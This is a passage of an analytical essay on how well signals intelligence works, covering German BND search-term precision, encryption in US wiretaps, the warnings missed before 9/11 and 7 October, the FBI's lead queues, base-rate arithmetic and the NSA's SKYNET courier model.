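|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 6,841,725 | 278 | 24,600 hits |
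| 2010 | 37,338,517 | 213 | 175,000 hits |
| 2011 | 2,875,000 | 290 | 9,900 hits |
| 2012 | 851,691 | 288 | 3,000 hits |

Precision rose almost sixtyfold between 2010 and 2012, but the number of relevant items rose by only about a third and was hardly higher than in 2009. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing junk. This is clearest in the terrorism search, where hits fell from 329,628 in 2011 to 1,804 in 2012 while the number of relevant items went from 136 to 137. Precision alone is a misleading measure here, because it rose nearly 200-fold in a year while the BND learned about as much as before.

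Removing the junk still saved work. If a member of staff needed five seconds to reject a hit, checking every hit in 2012 would have taken about 1,200 hours, or four hours for each relevant item. In 2010 it would have taken 52,000 hours, the full-time work of about 30 people, or more than 240 hours for each relevant item. Staff probably spent less time than this, because software could have rejected some of the spam before anyone saw it.

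The panel attributed the peak to a worldwide wave of spam and the later fall to improvements in the BND's automatic selection. It cited estimates that about 90 per cent of international email was spam. Content terms can include common words from the news, which often appear in spam too. Most of the hits in 2010 were emails, but only 12 emails proved relevant, all of them from the arms search. The terrorism search caught 10.2 million emails, none of which was judged relevant. All 29 of its relevant items came from its other 4,804 hits, which included phone calls and posts on web forums.

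A lawyer who sued the BND over the 2010 searches argued that neither spam nor a longer list of terms could account for the rise, according to the Federal Administrative Court's judgment, *Rechtsschutz gegen Anordnung einer strategischen Beschränkung des Telekommunikationsverkehrs durch den Bundesnachrichtendienst* (2014). He suspected instead that the BND had expanded its capacity or searched for everyday words such as "atom" and "bomb". The BND had blacked out the terms in the document it gave the court, and the judges declined to ask for them. They dismissed the case without ruling on the cause of the rise, because he could not show that the BND had caught any of his own messages.

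The two explanations are compatible, since spam matches a content term only if spammers use that word. The number of terms was not the main factor, because the arms search used about 13,000 in the first half of both 2010 and 2012, yet its hits fell by 97 per cent. Removing spam might not explain the whole fall. If 90 per cent of the 2010 hits were spam, deleting all of it would have left 3.7 million hits, more than four times the 2012 total. Either spam made up an even larger share of the hits, or the BND also removed other material or changed some of its search terms.

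### Shorter lists of terms

In later years the BND searched with far fewer terms. According to the panel's report for 2016, it used 179 arms terms in the first half of the year and 200 in the second, compared with more than 11,000 in each half of 2012. The 2016 searches found 19 relevant communications, or about one for every ten terms, compared with one for every 116 in 2012.

However, the arms search found 82 per cent fewer relevant items than in 2012. If the BND had removed only useless terms, the number should have stayed close to the 2012 figure of 107. Some of the discarded terms may have been catching useful messages, or the people of interest may have moved to encrypted services, where content terms cannot match the text. The panel had stopped reporting the number of hits, so outsiders could not tell how far precision had improved. Precise terms do not guarantee results. In each half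 of 2016, a search for cyberattacks used 1,144 terms and found nothing relevant. That search ended in March 2019.

In 2022 the interior ministry approved 1,440 search terms in the first half of the year and 1,286 in the second, a total of 2,726 if a term renewed in July counts twice. The BND captured 543 communications and wrote 22 reports. The yearly number of captured communications had fallen by more than 99.9 per cent in ten years.

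The 22 reports from 543 communications, or 4 per cent, can't be compared directly with the 0.03 per cent of 2012, which is the share of communications found relevant. A relevant communication is a single message or call that the BND decided to keep, while a report is a document that may draw on several of them. If each of the 22 reports used three messages that no other report used, at least 66 of the 543 communications were relevant, or 12 per cent. If each pair of reports came from one message, the number might be only 11, or 2 per cent.

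The report for 2021, *Bericht über die Durchführung des Gesetzes zur Beschränkung* (2024), shows which searches led to reports. The BND captured 691 communications that year and wrote 59 reports, 45 of them on arms, ten on people smuggling and four on terrorism. The arms search had by far the worst precision in 2012, but nine years later, with only about 400 terms at a time, it supplied three quarters of the reports. Its poor precision in 2012 therefore probably came from the long list of terms rather than the subject. In 2021 the BND passed personal data on to other authorities five times within Germany and never abroad.

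Outsiders can no longer calculate precision for recent years, though the panel still receives the figures in secret. In 2026 the opposition party Die Linke asked how many of the communications captured in 2022 and 2023 had proved relevant. In *Informationsumfang im Berichtswesen zu Eingriffen der Nachrichtendienste in die Grundrechte* (2026), the federal government refused to answer, arguing that publishing such details would expose the agencies' methods and let people under surveillance adapt. This argument is stronger for a breakdown by subject, which might show where the BND is looking, than for a single yearly total. The yearly totals for 2009 to 2012 were public and revealed little about which words or addresses the BND was using.

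### Who checks the search terms

Search terms should be easier to remove if someone regularly checks whether they work. In 2016 the panel found serious faults in how the BND chose its terms. Until well into 2013, the BND had checked only whether a term plausibly fitted the government's list of intelligence priorities. It did not regularly weigh the intrusion against the benefit, even for politically sensitive targets. It also used terms from foreign agencies, some of which arrived scrambled, so its own staff could not read them.

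The BND set up a quality-control unit in early 2016. A lawyer heads it, and its staff need several years' experience in signals intelligence. Two people check each search term, and they check the record again whenever someone changes it. Software runs tests, and staff also examine samples by hand. The panel's investigator spent nearly three years examining the results, which included reading the BND's rules, testing samples of terms and watching staff enter them. *Qualitätssicherung bei der Einsteuerung von Telekommunikationsmerkmalen in der strategischen Fernmeldeaufklärung des Bundesnachrichtendienstes* (2021) reports that the panel found no breaches of the law and called the new process a clear improvement.

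These checks mainly establish that a term is lawful, fits the BND's mission and has a written justification, so the name of a machine part could pass them all and still bring in 600 useless emails a year. The panel came closest to addressing this problem when it recommended that the BND keep statistics on the samples it checks by hand and on what it does about the results. Recording each term's hits, relevant items and reports would be more useful for judging yield, because the BND could then drop the terms that never produce anything relevant.

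The panel's counts of hits also leave out communications between foreigners abroad, which fall under a separate law and a separate oversight body, the Unabhängiger Kontrollrat. Intercepting them may well be the larger part of the BND's work, since its task is foreign intelligence. Precision could be higher there, because the BND has more freedom to search for particular people's numbers and addresses, but this cannot be confirmed from the published figures.

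### Messages that matter and messages nobody saw

The BND itself decides which items are relevant, and a count of them, like a count of suspects, gives trivial and vital ones the same weight. In 2022, for example, the BND used 43 search terms in five cases of kidnapped Germans and wrote two reports. If one of them helped to free a hostage, it may have been worth more than all 22 reports from the other searches, but if both repeated what the family had already told the police, they were worth almost nothing.

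Precision also does not measure recall, the share of all relevant items that a search finds. In 2012 the arms search found 107 relevant items. If the traffic contained 120, the search found 89 per cent of them, but if it contained 10,000, the search found about 1 per cent. The precision would be the same in both cases. The steady number of relevant items after 2010 suggests that the BND's better filters did not throw away much of value, but it does not show what the search terms had missed from the start. To find out, staff would have to read a random sample of messages that matched no term. This would intrude on people with no known connection to any danger, and relevant messages are so rare that a sample of a few thousand would probably contain none.

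## Where useful information is lost between interception and action

An intercepted message can prevent harm only if someone reads it, understands it and acts on it in time. The German figures cover only one part of that process, separating relevant messages from junk.

Useful information can go missing at four points. The agency may never collect a message, or may collect it but be unable to decrypt it. It may store the message without anyone looking at it in time. An analyst may read it without seeing what it means. Or someone may understand it and pass on a warning that changes nothing. Each kind of loss leaves different traces, and software could fix some kinds much more easily than others.

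| Point of loss | What an evaluator would find afterwards | What better software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Never collected, or encrypted | No readable copy in the files, though captured phones or witnesses show that the message existed | Little directly, though cheaper processing might let the agency cover more people |
| Collected but not read | A copy that nobody opened, or that staff translated only after the event | A great deal, by transcribing, translating and ranking |
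| Read but not recognised | A log showing that an analyst opened it, followed by no report or by a harmless explanation | Something, by finding older reports that fit |
| Recognised but not acted on | A dated warning with named recipients, and no order or inquiry after it | Little, beyond tracking each lead and sending reminders |

Losses at each stage compound. Suppose 1,000 messages contain something useful about a threat. The agency collects 600 of them in readable form, staff read 180 of those, analysts recognise 90, and somebody acts on 45. Translation software that doubled the number read would also double the number acted on, to 90, if analysts and investigators kept up. Tapping more cables, so that the agency collected 800 messages instead of 600, would raise the number acted on only to 60. If investigators had time for only 45 cases, neither change would help unless the extra messages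 were more useful than the ones they displaced.

### What the agency never had

On 7 October 2023 thousands of Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, had for years tracked senior Hamas leaders but deliberately not monitored lower-ranking commanders and fighters. According to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, military investigators found that even during the attack the unit supplied no location data from the thousands of phones and radios the fighters were using inside Israel. One captured fighter said he had phoned his commander to report that he was going back for a grenade launcher he had forgotten.

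Unit 8200 overlooked Hamas's tactical communications in 2022, although an officer in the army's Gaza Division had recommended intercepting them, according to a television report summarised in Israel National News' *Aftermath of October 7th massacre*. The gap therefore came from a choice of targets. Many of the fighters belonged to units that Israel already knew about, so a longer target list might have filled the gap as well as the store of all Gaza's phone metadata that supporters of bulk collection could argue for. If the unit left out the tactical communications because it had too few Arabic speakers to listen to them, cheap transcription would weaken that reason.

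Better analysis cannot recover information lost to encryption. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at the two ends of a conversation hold the keys, so an agency that taps the cable gets text it cannot read. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) lists Signal, WhatsApp and RCS, the successor to the ordinary text message, as services that use it. RCS messages between Apple and Android phones gained this protection in May 2026 (Klosowski, 2026, *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*).

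No agency publishes the share of its intercepts that it cannot read. The nearest public figures are for American criminal wiretaps, which U.S. Courts reports every year. The table shows federal taps only. The Intercept (2016) reported the 2015 figures, and the 2024 total is an estimate based on the 32 per cent fall that followed.

| Year | Federal taps authorised | Taps that met encryption | Taps in which officials could not decrypt it |
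|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,403 | 6 (0.4%) | 4 |
| 2024 | about 1,280 | 350 (27%) | 313 |
| 2025 | 873 | 296 (34%) | 269 |

State wiretaps show the same pattern. Officials encountered encryption in 229 of them in 2025, up from seven in 2015, and failed to decrypt it in 217 of those cases. Encrypted taps fell between 2024 and 2025 only because judges authorised fewer taps.

These figures probably understate the problem for the police. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, said in 2015 that agents who expect a suspect to use encryption often don't seek a tap (The Intercept, 2015). The figures are also only a rough guide to foreign intelligence, because about half of the applications concerned drugs and the count leaves out the NSA's warrantless collection. A tap that encountered encryption may still have picked up some unencrypted calls.

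Police and intelligence agencies can sometimes get around encryption by gaining access to the device. *German police read WhatsApp messages without cracking encryption* (Corvin, 2026) cites documents, described by the news site Netzpolitik, which show that German police read messages by linking an extra device to a suspect's account. This may expose 45 days of Signal history. Because the method works against one chosen person at a time, it is a better substitute for targeted interception than for bulk interception. The law may also change. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, warned on 4 December that a must-pass bill might include the STOP CSAM Act, which EFF regards as a threat to encrypted messaging.

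### What encryption leaves visible

Encrypting content leaves much of the metadata exposed. According to leaked papers published by The Intercept (2016), GCHQ's definition of metadata covers location data, browsing histories and even login passwords, and in 2010 the agency was already storing records of people's use of WhatsApp and Viber. Someone tapping a cable can usually still see when a phone connected to a messaging service and how much data passed.

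That is less than an old phone record contained, because app messages go through the company's servers and a tap shows only that each person connected to the company. An agency can ask the company who contacted whom, if the company keeps such records and will answer. Otherwise the agency has to infer the link from the timing of the two people's traffic.

Suppose a service has 100 million users and one in 1,000 of them receives a message in any given second. When a suspect sends a message, about 100,000 people, including the recipient, receive something in the same second. A second message to the same person cuts the list to about 100, and a third probably leaves only the recipient. In practice, delays, group chats and shared connections make the list shrink more slowly, and the agency must be able to see the traffic at both ends.

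This kind of search needs connection records for everyone on the service, almost all of whom are irrelevant. Encryption may therefore make an agency rely more on bulk metadata, while hiding the content that most of GCHQ's best reports drew on at the time of Anderson's review.

### Collected but not read

The clearest public account of unread material comes from British official papers from 2009 and 2010, which Snowden later took and The Intercept published. In a draft report for the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, officials said MI5 could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully" and might miss life-saving intelligence in data it already held. In a March 2010 paper, they wrote that, outside the highest-priority cases, investigators received raw, unfiltered internet data and often did not assess it fully because doing so took too long.

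An earlier study measured the problem in PRESTON, a programme that intercepted the calls, messages and internet data of people and organisations named on ministerial warrants. In one six-month period it collected more than five million communications, and staff did not view 97 per cent of them. This was targeted collection, so choosing targets in advance does not by itself prevent a backlog. If each item took 30 seconds to check, viewing everything would have occupied about 48 people full-time for those six months.

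The 97 per cent is the share of material that staff did not read, which may be much larger than the share of useful information they missed. Much internet traffic is trivial, and if staff picked the right 3 per cent, they may have seen most of what mattered. They could have tested this by reading a random sample of the rest, which the warrants already covered. If they had read 3,000 of those items and found nothing useful, they could have been 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was useful. Even then, there could have been more than 4,000 useful items among the 4.85 million that nobody had viewed.

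The officials who wrote for the Treasury may also have had a reason to stress the shortage of staff and tools. The Intercept asked whether such problems had contributed to the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013, since MI5 already knew of both killers. The papers date from three years before the murder, so they cannot be used to settle the question. Silkie Carlo of Liberty argued that an agency unable to read what it had could not justify collecting more. Her argument is strong as long as staff time limits how much the agency can read, but weakens as software takes over the first reading.

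In the best-known case of intercepts being read late, the NSA picked up two messages in Arabic on 10 September 2001, one saying "the match begins tomorrow" and the other "tomorrow is zero hour", according to CBS News. Nobody translated them until 12 September, the day after al-Qaeda's attacks. *US intercepted al-Qa'ida warning on 10 September* (Buncombe, 2002) reported that the NSA had graded them "high priority" but not "top priority".

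Faster translation would have prevented this delay but probably would not have changed anything else. The messages gave no place, method or target, and officials told CNN (2002) that they did not consider the messages actionable.

### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained why such messages look much clearer afterwards. She studied how Japan had surprised the United States in 1941 although American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. She distinguished signals, the clues that pointed to the coming attack, from noise, the clues that were irrelevant or pointed somewhere else. In her view the Americans had plenty of signals, but they were mixed with evidence for other dangers, such as a Japanese move into South-East Asia. After the attack, the signals were easy to pick out.

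An evaluator who searches the files after a disaster knows what to look for and will nearly always find some suggestive item. Finding one does not prove that a competent analyst would have noticed it at the time. It helps to check how often similar items had arrived when nothing followed.

There is a partial answer for the messages of 10 September. Hayden (2002), in *Statement for the Record*, told Congress that the NSA had received more than 30 warnings that summer that something was imminent, and that none had matched an attack. A simple statistical rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives the next warning about a 3 per cent chance of coming true. This estimate is rough, since several warnings may have concerned the same plot. Hayden also pointed out that the Afghan commander Ahmad Shah Massoud had just been assassinated, so the speakers might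 have been referring to that.

Hayden admitted that in early 1999 the NSA received information linking the name of Nawaf al-Hazmi, later one of the 9/11 hijackers, with al-Qaeda, but did not pass it on because its content seemed unexceptional. He thought the loss was small, because the agency reported on al-Hazmi in early 2000 and a report in 1999 would have added only a surname.

According to Ynetnews, the Israeli military's inquiry into the night of 6 October 2023 found that officers received at least five warning signs, including the activation of dozens of SIM cards in Gaza and suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units. The officers found a plausible explanation for each one, mainly that similar things had happened before without an attack.

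An officer who judges signs one at a time can reason well at every step and still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose an attack comes on one night in 10,000, and each sign appears on one quiet night in 20 but on half of the nights before an attack. A single sign raises the chance of an attack only to about 0.1 per cent, so an officer who dismisses it will nearly always be right. Five independent signs raise it to about 91 per cent. But signs often share a cause. The officers thought leaks from a cabinet meeting had made Hamas fear that Israel was about to assassinate its leaders, and that fear could have produced all the signs. In that case, five signs would raise the chance of an attack little more than one would.

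Software is good at combining information like this if it has all the relevant information. That night, most officers had only some of it, partly because the intelligence services restricted what they shared to protect their sources. The investigators concluded that one authority with all the information would probably have issued an alert, but a program subject to the same restrictions would have lacked some of it too.

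A flawed assumption also falsely reassured Israeli intelligence. It expected Hamas's elite fighters, the Nukhba, to go down into tunnels before a raid, which would make their phones disappear from the network. When a colonel asked about the phones that night, he was told they were still in range, according to Israel Hayom (2024). This was reassuring only if Hamas could not attack without first sending the fighters underground, and the Hamas plan that Israel already held described a mass assault above ground.

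Roni Numa, a retired general who led a review of how the military had handled that plan, blamed too much faith in technology. He said in July 2026 that he was shocked to find serious people in the units who believed that speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). He did not link this belief to any particular missed message. But his distinction is sound, because transcription gets more messages read, but recognising what they mean takes knowledge of Hamas, whether from a person or a more capable program.

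### Warnings that changed nothing

Israel had known about the Hamas plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", since 2018, and Military Intelligence obtained a detailed version in May 2022. In July 2022 the head of operations ordered preparations based on it, but no action followed, according to Ynetnews. The Operations Directorate discussed the plan only twice that year. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, learned of it only after the attack.

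Most senior officers thought the plan described the force Hamas wanted to build, not something it was about to do. Only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry it out. One of them, a sergeant in Unit 8200 known as "V.", emailed senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack to say that the plan no longer existed only on paper. According to IDA, an American defence research institute, a lieutenant colonel answered her warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me".

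This is hard to classify as either a failure to recognise the threat or a failure to act on it, because the sergeant recognised it and the people who could have moved troops did not. It makes sense for an evaluator to record the loss at the point where the warning stopped, because any repair would have to start there. Translating more Arabic would not have helped, since the detailed plan was already in the files and people had read it.

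A search tool might have helped in one respect, by matching the plan to its earlier version. Some senior officers who reviewed the plan in the year before the war did not know that Israel had found the core of it in 2018. Had they known that Hamas had been developing it for five years, they might have asked for more troops on the border.

The Israeli evidence comes mostly from the military investigating itself. Fabian reports in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel* that a later expert panel judged many of the first inquiries inadequate, and that nobody had properly investigated how the plan was handled before Numa was appointed. Numa's mandate covered officers but not politicians. Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry three years after the attack, and that critics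 feared evidence was disappearing.

An American example shows how a warning can get lost in ordinary office procedure. On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation schools, and asked headquarters to look into it. His evidence came from the bureau's own investigations rather than interception. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004), he marked the memo "routine" because he knew of no specific attack, and his office did not enter it in the FBI's computer system until 27 July.

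That system did not notify employees when it assigned them a lead, and it let them close one without recording what they had done. Its default deadline was 60 days, so a lead entered on 27 July would have fallen due on 25 September, two weeks after the attacks. Nobody at the FBI analysed the memo's theory or sent it to other agencies before the attacks. Better software could have notified employees of their leads, but it could not have fixed the shortage of analysts to study the theory.

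### How many leads investigators can follow

Any new lead has to join a large queue at the FBI. The bureau opened and closed about 127,000 assessments from 2018 through 2024, according to *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Assessments are first checks that need an authorised purpose but no specific evidence of wrongdoing.

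About 124,000 were Type I/II assessments, which look into particular activities or people, and about 14 per cent of those became investigations. That is roughly 17,700 assessments and 2,500 investigations a year. The rest were mostly Type III assessments, which look for threats and weaknesses more broadly, and 6 per cent of them led to an investigation.

These figures cover leads from all sources, on all federal crimes and national security threats. FBI officials said most of the tips behind Type I/II assessments come from the public, informants and other government agencies. The 14 per cent is therefore a poor measure of the quality of intercepted leads, and it is not comparable with the 1.2 per cent for Stellar Wind's tips, which had to meet a stricter standard.

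Some of the other 86 per cent were still useful because they ruled out a danger. Within 60 days, agents closed 63 per cent of the Type I/II assessments that went no further. But the agents who do these checks also have to follow up new leads.

Suppose a new filter on intercepted messages sends the FBI 5,000 leads a year, of which 2 per cent deserve an investigation, and the bureau gets no extra staff. The new leads produce 100 investigations. If they displace 5,000 typical assessments, the FBI loses about 700 other investigations. If agents can instead identify and drop the 5,000 weakest assessments, of which perhaps 1 per cent would have led to an investigation, the FBI loses only 50, for a net gain of 50. The filter's value therefore depends on both its precision and how well the bureau ranks its whole queue.

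The FBI already records how each assessment ends. If it also tagged the ones that began with an intercepted message, an evaluator could compare their results with those of assessments that began with public tips. This tagging would cost far less than another cable tap, and Robert Mueller regretted that it was not done in Stellar Wind.

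## Searching a whole population for unknown suspects

An agency can search bulk data for leads in two ways. A link-based search, such as contact chaining, starts from a known suspect. In a pattern-based search, software scores everyone in the data on how closely their behaviour resembles that of a terrorist or smuggler. Only a pattern-based search could find a plotter with no connection to any known suspect, but most of the people it flags are likely to be innocent.

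People use the term "data mining" for both pattern-based searches and contact chaining, which has confused the debate. A 2007 US law requires federal agencies to report their data mining to Congress every year. In *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* (2009), the computer scientist Ted Senator pointed out that the law covers only pattern-based searches, not contact chaining. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), Jim Harper told a Senate committee that secrecy made it hard to tell which programmes mined data, let alone whether it worked. He also suggested that a success officials credited to data mining may have come from following links.

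### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a country of 50 million people contains 500 targets. The base rate, the share of people who are targets, is 1 in 100,000. A detector that scores everyone has a recall of 99 per cent, so it flags 495 of the targets. Its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent people it flags by mistake, is 0.1 per cent, so it also flags about 50,000 others. Only about 1 per cent of the people it flags are targets, although it classifies 99.9 per cent of the population correctly.

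Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result for any numbers. Call the number of targets T and the number of other people N. Before the search, the odds that a person is a target are T to N. The detector flags recall × T targets and false-alarm rate × N other people. Dividing one by the other gives

odds after a flag = (T ÷ N) × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate)

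In the example, the odds before a flag are 1 to 99,999, and recall divided by the false-alarm rate is 990. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 101 after a flag.

Raising recall from 99 to 100 per cent improves the odds that a flag is right by only about 1 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth improves them tenfold. For half the flags to be right, recall divided by the false-alarm rate must be about 100,000. To meet that ratio, a detector with 99 per cent recall could flag only about one in every 100,000 innocent people.

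The other way to improve the odds is to search a group in which targets are more common. The table assumes 99 per cent recall throughout.

| Who is searched | Share who are targets | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Whole population | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 9% |
| Whole population | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 50% |
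| People two hops from a suspect | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| A suspect's direct contacts | 1 in 200 | 0.1% | 83% |
| A suspect's direct contacts | 1 in 200 | 1% | 33% |

About 1 per cent of the people the same detector flags in the whole population are targets, compared with 83 per cent of those it flags among a suspect's contacts. The second figure assumes that 1 in 200 contacts is a target, which is plausible given that 1.2 per cent of Stellar Wind's tips proved significant.

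The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it. A detector that rarely flags strangers by mistake may often wrongly flag a suspect's brother, neighbours and workmates, because they travel the same roads and phone the same people. If its false-alarm rate is ten times as high among them as among strangers, only a third of its flags are right.

Link-based search also misses anyone with no link to a known suspect. If only 50 of the 500 targets have been in touch with one, even a perfect search of contacts leaves 450 undiscovered. The detector for the whole population would find 495 of the 500, but agents would also have to investigate 50,000 innocent people. At two days per check, the work would occupy about 450 agents for a year, or some 200 working days for each target found. A government might well accept that to find so many terrorists. The base-rate calculation alone therefore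 does not rule out searching a whole population, and opponents also have to show that nobody can build a detector as good as the one in the example.

### SKYNET

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides from June 2012 in which NSA staff described their attempt to find couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They had a few phones that couriers used, and wanted to find others that "behave similarly". They scored about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The number of people was probably smaller, since someone with two SIM cards could count twice. They deliberately used no contact chaining, so the search was purely pattern-based.

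They calculated 80 features from each phone's metadata. One was the number of different mobile phone masts it had used, because couriers travel more than most people. Their simplest detector averaged the couriers' features and ranked every other phone by its closeness to that average, but it worked badly. They then used a random forest, which builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and combines their results.

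To test it, they held back one courier phone at a time, trained the forest on the remaining couriers and 100,000 random Pakistani phones, and checked how highly it scored the phone they had held back. They treated all the random phones as innocent. For the final version, they added phone numbers from NSA intelligence reports containing the word "courier" to the training data. The table gives each detector's false-alarm rate when it misses half the couriers.

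| Detector | False-alarm rate | Wrong flags among 55 million | Phones in the top 500 that the NSA was already monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 expected |
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% | 11 million | Not given |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest, with numbers from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* drew attention to the figure of 99,000. The final detector was far better, but most of the phones it flagged would still have belonged to innocent people unless Pakistan had thousands of courier phones. Its recall was 6,250 times its false-alarm rate, so half its flags would be right only if about one phone in 6,250, or about 8,800 phones in Pakistan, belonged to a courier. If there were 500 courier phones, the detector would flag 250 of them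 and 4,400 others, so about 5 per cent of its flags would be right.

### Seven examples

Even these figures are uncertain, because the NSA had only seven examples of known couriers. Each example was a phone number paired with a SIM card, so the seven may have come from fewer people. If the detector found four of the seven examples, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 90 per cent.

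The false-alarm rate is just as uncertain. For the detector to miss half the couriers, the analysts had to set its threshold near the middle score of the seven. Only about eight of the 100,000 random phones scored above it, a rate of 0.008 per cent. If the courier with that middle score had travelled less during the period, several times as many phones could have scored above the threshold.

Patrick Ball, who directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argued in Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) that there were too few known terrorists to train and test such a model, and that the results would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for both. The slides partly address this criticism, because they show that the analysts did hold back each courier. It is less clear whether they used the same 100,000 random phones for training and testing.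 If they did, the forest had already been trained to treat those phones as innocent, and its false-alarm rate on the other 55 million would be higher than the slides suggest.

The analysts also chose the extra training examples partly by the behaviour that the model was supposed to discover, because they kept only numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. This would have excluded a courier who rarely travels.

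The slides also report the average of one divided by each courier's rank, which was about 1/10 for the forest trained on known couriers only. One courier in second place, another in fifth and the other five far down the list would give that average, so it does not mean that a typical courier ranked tenth. The average fell to 1/14 after the analysts added the numbers from reports, so the final detector was worse by this measure. The closing slide nevertheless lists the 1/10 next to the final detector's false-alarm rate.

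The best evidence that SKYNET found something is that the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 phones with the highest scores (last column of the table), about 33 times as many as random choice would have produced. But the agency monitors phones for many reasons, so these 21 were not necessarily couriers. Some may have appeared in the reports that supplied the training data, in which case finding them again proves little. Nobody outside the NSA knows who used the other 479.

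A detector's 99 per cent recall would be hard to verify for the same reason. To be 95 per cent confident that recall was at least that high, an agency would have to test the detector on about 300 known targets without a miss. In a country with 500 targets, it would already have to know more than half of them.

### How the NSA used the scores

One slide names Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the probable user of the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. It labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and gives his terrorist watch list number. According to The Intercept (2015), Zaidan had spent his career reporting on the Taliban and al-Qaeda, and had interviewed Osama bin Laden. He denied belonging to either group.

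A journalist who travels to meet militants produces much the same phone records as a courier who carries their messages, so the model had probably found the pattern its builders were looking for. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ 2015) warned that treating such reporting as evidence of terrorism could discourage vital work in Pakistan, where reporters routinely interview militants. Zaidan's watch-list number suggests that the government already suspected him when SKYNET scored his phone, on grounds The Intercept found unclear, so his case does not show that an algorithm put him on the list. NSA analysts did, however, take a high score for a journalist as a sign that their method worked.

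Commentators disagreed about what happened to people with high scores. emptywheel's *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims* linked the courier label to American drone strikes and called Zaidan lucky that the CIA had not killed him. Nextgov found the programme's purpose unclear, and Popular Science said the NSA might since have refined or abandoned SKYNET.

A second NSA presentation, ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), supports a less alarming reading. It lists the program's three steps as a flow of data, automated analysis in bulk, and triage by analysts. According to the copy that The Intercept published, the courier model was one of several automated tests. Others looked for phones that received calls but made none, or whose owners often changed SIM cards. The presentation suggests that a score gave analysts a lead to review. It does not show how carefully they reviewed these leads, or what the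 government did with the names that passed review.

A court might have settled the matter when Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American, brought what his lawyer called an "assassination case", but the government invoked state secrets and the judge dismissed it. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports that the NSA did not answer when asked whether it still used the programme.

The harm from wrong flags depends on what the agency does with them. If 95 per cent of flags are wrong and each leads an analyst to spend ten minutes checking a file, the harm is mostly wasted staff time and some loss of privacy. If even a few flags lead to strikes without further evidence, strikes at the same error rate will kill innocent people.

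### Jonas and Harper's case against prediction

The best-known argument against this kind of search predates SKYNET. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) argued that following links works for finding terrorists but prediction does not. Jonas was a data analysis specialist at IBM, and Harper worked on information policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

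Jonas and Harper began with the 9/11 hijackers. By August 2001 the government knew that two of them, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had links to al-Qaeda and might be in the United States. The FBI assigned one agent to look for al-Mihdhar and allowed 30 days to start the search. Al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego telephone directory. The hijackers had shared flats, a credit card, phone numbers and a frequent-flyer account, so anyone who found two of them could have begun to trace the others. Jonas and Harper admitted that this is easy to say afterwards, but the search they described needed no new technology and no data on people without links to the suspects.

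Their first objection to prediction was the lack of examples. Banks can teach software to spot credit card fraud because they see thousands of cases every year. Major terrorist attacks happen once every few years, and each differs from the last, so there is no stable pattern to learn. Looking for any unusual behaviour instead would flag vast numbers of harmless people, while terrorists could avoid detection by acting normally.

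They also objected to the number of false alarms. Even with very good data, more than 90 per cent of the people marketers target never buy anything. Marketers can accept this because each mistake costs only a dollar or so for a wasted letter. In a terrorism investigation, each false alarm uses up agents' time and exposes an innocent person to surveillance. Bruce Schneier made a similar comparison in *Data Mining for Terrorists* (2006) and argued that "throwing more hay on the pile" does not make a needle easier to find.

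Jonas and Harper's main example was a list that Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, drew up shortly after 9/11. Asher used ethnicity, religion and other traits to pick out the 1,200 people in the United States he considered the biggest threats. Five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper stressed that more than 99 per cent of the names on the list were wrong, even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how.

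The objection about hindsight is stronger than the one about false alarms. Asher's list of 1,200 people included five of the 19 hijackers, while 1,200 people chosen at random from the whole country would almost certainly have included none. The FBI now opens more than 1,200 assessments in an average month, so it could have checked everyone on the list. The list would have been extremely valuable in August 2001, but Asher could not have produced it then because nobody knew which traits to look for. A list built on the traits of the last attackers may also miss the next ones, and it exposes a whole religious community to suspicion.

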